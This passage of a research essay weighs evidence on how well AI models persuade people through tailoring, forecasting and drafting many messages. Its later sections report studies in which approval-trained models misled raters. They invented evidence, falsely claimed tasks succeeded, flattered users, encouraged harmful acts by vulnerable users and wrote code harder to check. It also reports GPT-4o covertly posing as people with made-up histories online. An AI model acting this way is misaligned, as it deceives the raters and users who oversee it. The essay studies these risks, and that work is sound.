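The generic and tailored messages may have had similar results partly because they made similar arguments. An analysis of the texts found that their wording differed, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. Argyle and colleagues wanted the arguments to be similar so that they could isolate the effect of customizing a message. Because tailoring mostly changed how GPT-4 presented an argument, the experiments are weak evidence about what a persuader could gain by choosing a different argument for each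 reader.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had 76,977 participants, enough to measure a gain that would have gone undetected in the other trials. British adults discussed political issues with AI models, some of which had information about the person they were talking to. There were three methods of using this information. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. The other two used the opinion, the explanation and nine demographic and political facts in training, either to adjust the model or to build a system that chose the most promising of several replies.

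Across all three methods, personal information made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so the relative gain was about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. This result is consistent with the two earlier trials, since 0.43 points is within Hackenburg and Margetts' margin of error and too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect.

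The estimate may understate the value of knowing about a person, because even a model without personal information could learn something from the person's replies. The 0.43 points are only the additional gain from having information in advance.

Other changes mattered more than tailoring. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence gained 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the audience's values, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

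### Trials that favour tailoring

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total, they tested messages that ChatGPT had written to suit people's personality, political ideology or moral values. Overall, the personalized messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones.

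In one of these experiments, Matz and colleagues compared liberal and conservative appeals by politicians. People rated the appeals that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. For each standard deviation increase in how liberal a participant was, the donation to a politician using the liberal appeal rose by about $2 out of $100, relative to the donation to a politician using the conservative appeal.

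Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a similar advantage for political ads that suited people's personalities. They call the effects "rather small" but argue that small effects add up across an electorate. In their simulation of 100,000 people, replacing a typical mismatch between ad and personality with a perfect match led 2,490 more people to rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale. They count these people as persuaded, but the ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind about the politics. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* also found higher ratings for targeted ads, even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

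In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

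But that comparison combines the effect of personal information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. To isolate tailoring, researchers need to compare GPT-4 with and without the personal information. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds for this comparison at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07), which is not statistically significant. The original paper had also reported a significant difference here because of a calculation error.

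If half the participants would have ended up above a certain level of agreement without tailoring, a 48.7% increase in the odds would raise that share to 60%, with a confidence interval of 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large gain from tailoring or none. Human debaters who received the facts did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

Two trials from 2026 used other kinds of information. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil measurements from a virtual reality headset while it argued with the wearer. Each of the 24 participants had two conversations with this adaptation and two without. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the adapted chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's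 position when the sensing was on.

That would be about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, or 22 times the gain from personalization in *The Levers*, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a gain of only 1 point. The sensors also may not have caused the difference. When sensing was on, the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. A more assertive style could have changed people's responses even if the measurements were useless. Researchers could check by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's measurements.

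In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested replies to toxic Reddit comments. About 4,800 people rated replies from seven versions of a system based on Llama 2, an older Meta model. Their ratings included how likely each reply was to persuade the commenter to be civil. Adding the preceding conversation to the prompt, with or without the commenter's earlier posts, improved some ratings. Four other tailored versions scored worse than generic replies on nearly every measure, although their replies seemed more human.

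Those failures are weak evidence against tailoring, because all four versions used models that had been trained further. In one version, 91% of the replies contained nothing recognisable as moderation. The original model never had this problem when given the same information about the conversation and the commenter.

The ratings came from onlookers, who may be wrong about what calms an abusive commenter. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies written for a particular hateful post could make its author more toxic, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

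### Why the trials disagree

The table compares the main trials. A fair test of tailoring measures whether people change their views or behaviour and compares the tailored message with the best general message available.

| | Comparison | Outcome | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Best single ad in earlier tests | Policy support | Up to 70% more effective, depending on the issue |
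| Hackenburg and Margetts | Untailored message | Attitudes | 1.4 points worse, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | Attitudes | No clear difference |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | AI without personal information | Attitudes | 0.43 points better |
| Salvi and colleagues | AI without personal information | Attitudes | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
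| Matz and colleagues, ideology experiment | Message for the opposite ideology | Ratings and donations | Better |
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads that suited the person less well | Ratings | Slightly better |
| Wei and colleagues | Chatbot without measurements or instructions to adapt | Ratings and attitudes | Better, but only 24 people |
| Cima and colleagues | Generic replies | Onlookers' ratings | Two versions sometimes better, four worse |

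The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Several of the positive results come from ratings, which are a poor guide to whether people change their minds. But Tappin and colleagues found a gain when they measured policy support, and Cima and colleagues found that most of the tailored versions were rated worse.

The comparison message probably matters more. In the example at the start of this section, sending each group its better message gives 3.75 points, and sending each its worse message gives 3. The 0.75-point difference is three times what targeting gains over sending A to everyone. An experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore exaggerate the value of tailoring.

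Comparing tailored messages only with mismatched ones can make tailoring look helpful when it does harm. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts' tailored messages beat those tailored to the wrong traits by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than the untailored message. The ideology experiment and the personality simulation both compare good matches with bad ones, so neither shows how tailored messages would do against a strong general message.

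Conversation doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a 2024 interview, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg suggested that a longer exchange might give a model more opportunity to use personal information. *The Levers* later found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but personal information still added little to their persuasiveness. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, possibly because theirs lasted at most a few minutes, while those in *The Levers* averaged nine.

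### What a small gain can mean

Audiences may respond so similarly that tailoring messages would gain little even with perfect forecasts. *The Levers* interprets its result as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in how they respond to messages.

But similar responses across audiences can't fully explain why tailoring made GPT-4's messages less persuasive on China and NATO. If everyone responds alike, a tailored message should do as well as a general one unless the tailoring itself weakens it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have predicted different groups' beliefs incorrectly, or reduced each group to a single typical opinion and produced stereotyped, off-putting messages. Either would be a forecasting failure, but GPT-4 may instead have predicted its readers' views accurately and used that information badly, for example by devoting part of a 200-word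 message to their traits instead of the best arguments.

In a published response, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and that demographic traits are too crude for tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts' *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) accepts the first point but disputes the second, because traits such as party, age and race strongly influence political attitudes and are the ones campaigns can obtain. The results of *The Levers* also count against the second point, since a person's own explanation of their opinion helped very little, even though it is much more specific than their age or party. Psychological traits might work better, but the evidence for them depends heavily on ratings and mismatched comparisons.

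Researchers could separate these explanations with a fixed set of messages. They would measure each message's effect on every group in half the sample, choose the best message for each group, and test those choices on the other half. A language model would also choose a message for each group, without seeing the results.

If the choices based on data barely beat the best single message, the audiences are too similar for targeting to help much, or the sample was too small to show how they differ. If those choices clearly beat the best single message but the model's choices don't, the problem is the model's forecasts. If the model chooses well among existing messages but gains nothing by writing tailored ones, it is not applying its forecasting ability when it writes.

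Forecasts about audiences can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, so they can be useful even when tailoring gains little. In the opening example, a campaign that can reach only half the audience would gain 4 points per person by sending A to group 1, compared with 3.5 if it chose people at random. That extra half point is twice the gain from targeting the messages perfectly. The trials of tailored messages don't test whether forecasts help in choosing whom to contact.

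Even a small gain may be worthwhile, because once a sender has personal data, a language model can tailor messages at very little extra cost.

### Saying more instead of tailoring

A persuader may not need tailoring if it supplies more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI beat elite debaters even after the debaters had practised against it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace, its 4.1-point advantage disappeared.

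The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 conditions, covering both people and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. This is only a correlation, and the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages. But once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

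The researchers examined 49 subgroups, including demographic, political and psychological groups, and the AI's advantage was significant in 45 of them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

Matching arguments to people might still be part of the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that someone who makes more claims may be more likely to hit on an argument that the other person is receptive to. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of moving a particular person, at least one would succeed 72% of the time with 12 claims and 98% of the time with 37. A persuader whose forecasts doubled each claim's chance would succeed 93% of the time with 12 claims, slightly less often than one who made 37 claims without forecasting.

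## Whether the forecasts are accurate enough to exploit people

Forecasts are more useful to a persuader who can send only one message than to one who can make 37 claims in a conversation and hardly needs to know which of them will work. Someone limited to one message can write many drafts and use forecasts to choose the most promising. The gain depends on how accurate the forecasts are, how many drafts there are and how much the drafts differ.

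### What picking the best forecast gains

Suppose a persuader forecasts the effect of n drafts and sends the one with the highest forecast. Compared with sending a random draft, the average gain is about

gain = ρ × σ × e(n).

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The highest of n forecasts is on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean forecast, and each standard deviation raises the expected true effect by ρ × σ points. The table shows the gains in percentage points when σ is 1 point.

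| Number of drafts | Perfect forecasts | ρ = 0.61 | ρ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.53 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.98 | 1.07 |

A forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.33 with messages' actual effects puts only 61% of message pairs in the right order, but choosing the draft it scores highest still yields a third of the gain from perfect forecasts. With 1,000 drafts to choose from, this forecaster gains more than one with a correlation of 0.61 and 10 drafts. Language models write and score drafts cheaply, so a persuader could partly make up for weak forecasts by producing more drafts.

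The spread of the true effects matters just as much as accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues estimated it at 1.4 points for the 2018 campaign ads and 0.3 for the 2020 presidential ads. With 10 drafts and a correlation of 0.33, the gain would be 0.71 points for the 2018 ads and 0.15 for the 2020 ads. If a million people saw the ad, that would mean about 7,100 extra supporters in 2018 and about 1,500 in 2020.

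The formula assumes that forecasts and true effects together follow a bell curve and that the drafts are independent draws from one pool. It also needs the correlation within that kind of pool, so GPT-4's 0.85 across unrelated experiments would be far too high for ten drafts about the same policy. Its correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 in the megastudies are a better guide, although sampling error makes them somewhat too low. Drafts from a single model may also be so similar that σ is smaller than for messages by rival campaigns.

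### When more drafts stop helping

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem about choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs that doesn't require a bell curve. Applied to messages, it gives

gain = n × Cov(true effect, U^(n−1)),

where Cov is the covariance across the pool and U is the share of drafts whose forecasts are no higher than this one's. If forecasts and effects do follow a bell curve, the result is the same as before. But the power n − 1 makes U^(n−1) tiny for all but the highest forecasts, so with many drafts the gain depends almost entirely on whether the forecasts are right at the very top. With 10 drafts, the winner comes from the top tenth of the pool 65% of the time. With 1,000, it practically always comes from the top hundredth.

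A forecaster that is accurate for most messages can still misjudge the ones it ranks highest. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.61 with actual persuasiveness for most drafts, but one draft in 100 contains a gimmick that always gets the highest forecast and is a point less persuasive than average. A persuader who sends the highest-ranked of 10 drafts usually avoids the gimmick and gains about 0.75 points on average. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the gimmick, and the average gain disappears. With 1,000, the persuader almost always sends the gimmick and loses a point. Repeatedly rewriting a message to raise its forecast is even riskier, which may explain why the AI-refined ad finished 43rd out of 50.

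Predicting which of two headlines will get more clicks is easier than picking the most-clicked headline from a larger set. The best model that Jung and An trained on clicks correctly ordered 87.4% of the pairs that clearly differed in clicks. But it identified the most-clicked headline in only 47.0% of tests, which had about four headlines on average and often no clear winner.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found the same difficulty in another field, where language models forecast which AI training runs would turn out best. On one set of runs, Claude Opus 5's forecasts had a high overall skill score of 0.80. Keeping the half of the runs with the best forecasts lost only 0.012 on a normalized scale compared with keeping the true best run, but keeping only the run with the best forecast lost 0.193, so forecasts are safer for making a shortlist than for picking the winner. Choosing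 runs by the optimistic end of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast range gave worse results than assuming that each run would stay where it was.

### Tests on people

Few studies have used forecasts to choose messages and then tested those messages on real people. The five vaccine posts that GPT-4 rated most harmful lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, but those were existing posts.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small language models to write messages that a simulated audience would prefer. For each product, the model wrote two sales pitches, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, each of whom chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most of them preferred and, in one version, also on the reasons they gave. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts.

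The researchers tested one of the trained models, a version of Llama, on real people. Participants saw one pitch the model wrote before training and one it wrote after, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the newer pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The simulated customers had chosen it about 55.9% of the time, so the whole gain seems to have carried over to real people.

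This is encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast with a simulated audience, but the test was easy. Participants compared two pitches side by side and spent no money. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, so we don't know whether the campaign statements would have changed any votes.

Other tests rely on ratings. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises counter-narratives, messages meant to rebut a harmful narrative, to raise the scores that a model judge gives them. Two people compared 360 pairs of these messages. At first, they agreed with the model's persuasiveness scores only when the scores were far apart, and they complained of bad grammar, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis. After the researchers improved the prompts, people agreed with the model's choice over 80%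 of the time when one message was a refined version, but they still couldn't distinguish messages of similar quality. A forecaster like this could weed out bad drafts but would be little help in choosing between good ones.

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) has a better design for testing message selection. It used digital twins of smokers to choose between 5 and 25 messages about quitting, and compared these choices with random ones and with the messages people had rated highest. The best versions predicted a person's exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time. But highly rated messages may not be the ones that get people to quit.

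Companies are already making decisions this way without such a test. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports twelve industry projects that used simulated feedback to choose between revisions of a design. Changing the audience information given to the simulation could change which revision won. By its own account, the paper doesn't establish any effect on real users.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the matter. A model would write 100 messages on each of several issues, and researchers would randomly assign people to read the message with the highest forecast, a random message or nothing. The difference in persuasion between the first two groups would be the gain in the formula. A fourth group could read the message with the highest forecast from only ten drafts, to test whether choosing from more drafts helps.

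### A forecaster trained on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes closest to this experiment. The researchers used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

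Using a reward model to choose replies increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, from 7.3 points without it. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not significant. An 8-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when it used the reward model.

The forecasts didn't need to be very good to achieve this. The average conversation lasted seven turns, so if the gains add up from turn to turn, each choice needed to gain only 2.32 / 7 ≈ 0.33 points. Dividing that by e(12), which is about 1.63, gives a ρ × σ of about 0.2. A correlation of 0.33 would be enough if the standard deviation across replies were 0.6 points. A weak forecaster can therefore be quite useful to a persuader who uses it at every turn.

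For leading commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leave the forecaster less to choose from. In the formula, that means a smaller σ, but a lower ρ would also reduce the gain, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The reward model also chose only among replies to a single prompt. Choosing among replies to several prompts would probably produce a larger gain, so the result may understate what the method can do.

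The reward model selected replies with more factual claims, but only about 1.15 more per conversation in the open models. Across the study's prompting strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, which would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must have selected for other qualities too, unless the claims in those replies were unusually effective.

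This experiment shows that forecasts can produce an advantage, but its forecaster was trained on tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion. A model without that training might be much worse at choosing messages. Advertisers have plenty of similar data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, an ad-writing model trained with a reward model that learned from the click rates of past ads, including pairs with the same image but different text.

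### Whether exploiting raters takes a forecast

Even a rough forecast might be accurate enough for a model to exploit its raters during feedback training. A persuader who chooses one message has one chance to benefit from a forecast, whereas a model in training gets ratings on a huge number of answers. If the model has even a slight tendency to write what raters will approve of, training can strengthen that tendency each time it leads to a high rating and discard the guesses that fail.

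Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a misleading tactic, and the extra approval they get quadruples the odds that an answer uses it in each round of training. After five rounds, 91% of the answers use the tactic, even if no single choice was clever.

The obvious objection is that this example doesn't require a forecast. The tactic could have appeared in 1% of answers by accident, and training on the ratings would have made it more common. Developers also usually score answers with a reward model, which forecasts what raters will approve of, so the model being trained doesn't need to forecast this itself. And feedback can teach a model far more than it could predict beforehand, as it did for Jung and An's small headline model.

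A good persuader may not need to understand its target. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded real people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. It did so largely by supplying information, without working out what each person didn't know. Both o3 and the human persuaders used approaches that would have failed on a perfectly rational target.

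The best reply is that training can only reward what the model tries. If the tactic starts in 0.01% of answers instead of 1%, the same five rounds bring it to only 9%. It may not spread at all, because a round of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including it. Similarly, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show mathematically that when training pressure is weak, a behaviour's frequency changes roughly in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is its initial frequency. Knowledge of people could raise p for the tactics most likely to work, and so determine which ones training finds first.

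A model could use manipulative tactics without forecasting whether they will work. People flatter, exaggerate and cite dubious evidence in the writing that models learn from, so a model may simply copy these tactics. Forecasting would help if it led the model to use a tactic more often with the people rating its answers, or on the questions, where it would work best. A skilled forecaster might also come up with a tactic that is rare in human writing and that random trial and error would be slow to find.

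It is also unclear how far evidence about voters applies to raters. A voter reading about immigration usually has an opinion already, and no answer key can settle the question. A rater has probably never seen the answer before and is trying to find out whether it is right. Raters could be harder to persuade because they are looking for mistakes, but only if they can check the answer.

Tailoring messages to voters has gained little, and a model may likewise not need to know much about individual raters to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites research that found people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model could exploit weaknesses like these in many raters at once.

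### What training for approval has done

Early experiments showed that training for approval can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small safety-trained model and rewarded it when simulated users gave a thumbs up. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who were tempted to do something harmful. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the training method found them only by random sampling.

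In some runs, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. Identifying these users was much easier than predicting how Republicans will respond to an ad, because the researchers had another model write signs of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' background information. The model being trained only had to learn that these signs went with approval, which was also simulated.

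*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested real people the same year. Participants had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more when they were right. The researchers ran the question-answering test with two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of this kind of task.

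| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate before training | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but raters became 24.1 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question (with the task-specific reward) and 18.3 points more likely to accept a faulty program. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

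In the programming test, the researchers, not the model, worked out how raters think, and the model learned to satisfy the forecast they supplied. The researchers noticed that raters usually tried a few simple test cases, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the judgments and whether the program worked.

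Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later explained more of the mechanism behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They proved that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are more common among the original model's highly rewarded answers. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the trained models' behaviour in every setup they tried. A few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even when correct answers receive higher rewards on average.

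El and Zou found that training models on simulated audiences also made harmful content, such as disinformation or misrepresentation, more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for another.

Dishonesty may often be a by-product rather than the reason a message succeeds. After training, one of El and Zou's models gained only 0.08 points in simulated sales, yet misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In *The Levers*, choosing replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, but telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. If false claims don't help to persuade people, a model may produce more of them after training without planning to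 deceive anyone.

None of these experiments isolates forecasting skill as the cause. Researchers change the reward and observe what the model learns, but the model's knowledge of people, writing ability and existing habits all enter into the training together. To separate them, researchers could first ask a model to forecast which of many wrong answers raters would accept, and record how often it produces each kind of answer. After training, they could check whether the tactics it had correctly forecast to work spread faster than equally common and equally well-rewarded tactics that it had misjudged. If so, forecasting would have contributed to the result, whereas if both spread at the same speed, the ratings alone would explain it.

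### Where the effects have gone

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued in November that AI's influence isn't visible outside experiments, although it should be if AI systems can already persuade people so well. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of the voters replied. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations had reached a real audience.

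Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to read what the AI writes, whereas voters can ignore a text message or close the door on a canvasser. Simon also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

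The chatbot campaign shows how large effects in experiments can be compatible with tiny ones in elections. If the 1.7% who replied each moved by 10 points, about as much as people do in experiments, the average effect across all the voters contacted would be 0.17 points. In *The Levers*, only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the campaign's average effect would fall to about 0.07 points, which is too small to see in an election result.

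The evidence from the election is therefore weaker than it looks. An ad can be AI-generated even if no model forecast its effect or chose its argument. Republicans might have lost by slightly more if the ads hadn't run, but nobody can tell without a control group. A polling error isn't much evidence of the ads' effect either, because polls taken during a campaign already include people the ads have persuaded. And OpenAI's first report came out in 2024, when models were much weaker.

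There is also some evidence of AI persuasion outside the lab. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on Change My View under false identities. It was more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users, whereas contractors in OpenAI's own tests had rated its arguments better than about 78% of people's. The AI invented personal histories, including work as a trauma counsellor, which an ethical experiment couldn't allow. Experiments may therefore understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do, although they overstate how many people would listen.

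Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and rates AI's overall persuasiveness as between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. When Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and professional fundraisers ask people to donate to Save the Children, the AI systems raised nearly three times as much as the fundraisers. But Linch notes that the donations were only fractions of a pound, so the result may not apply to larger decisions.

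The missing effects are much less reassuring for raters, who can't ignore a message because their job is to read it. Every judgment they make is also used to train the model. The bottleneck that Tadepalli and Simon describe would protect voters from a persuasive model, but it wouldn't protect raters. They need other protection, such as more time and better tools for checking answers.
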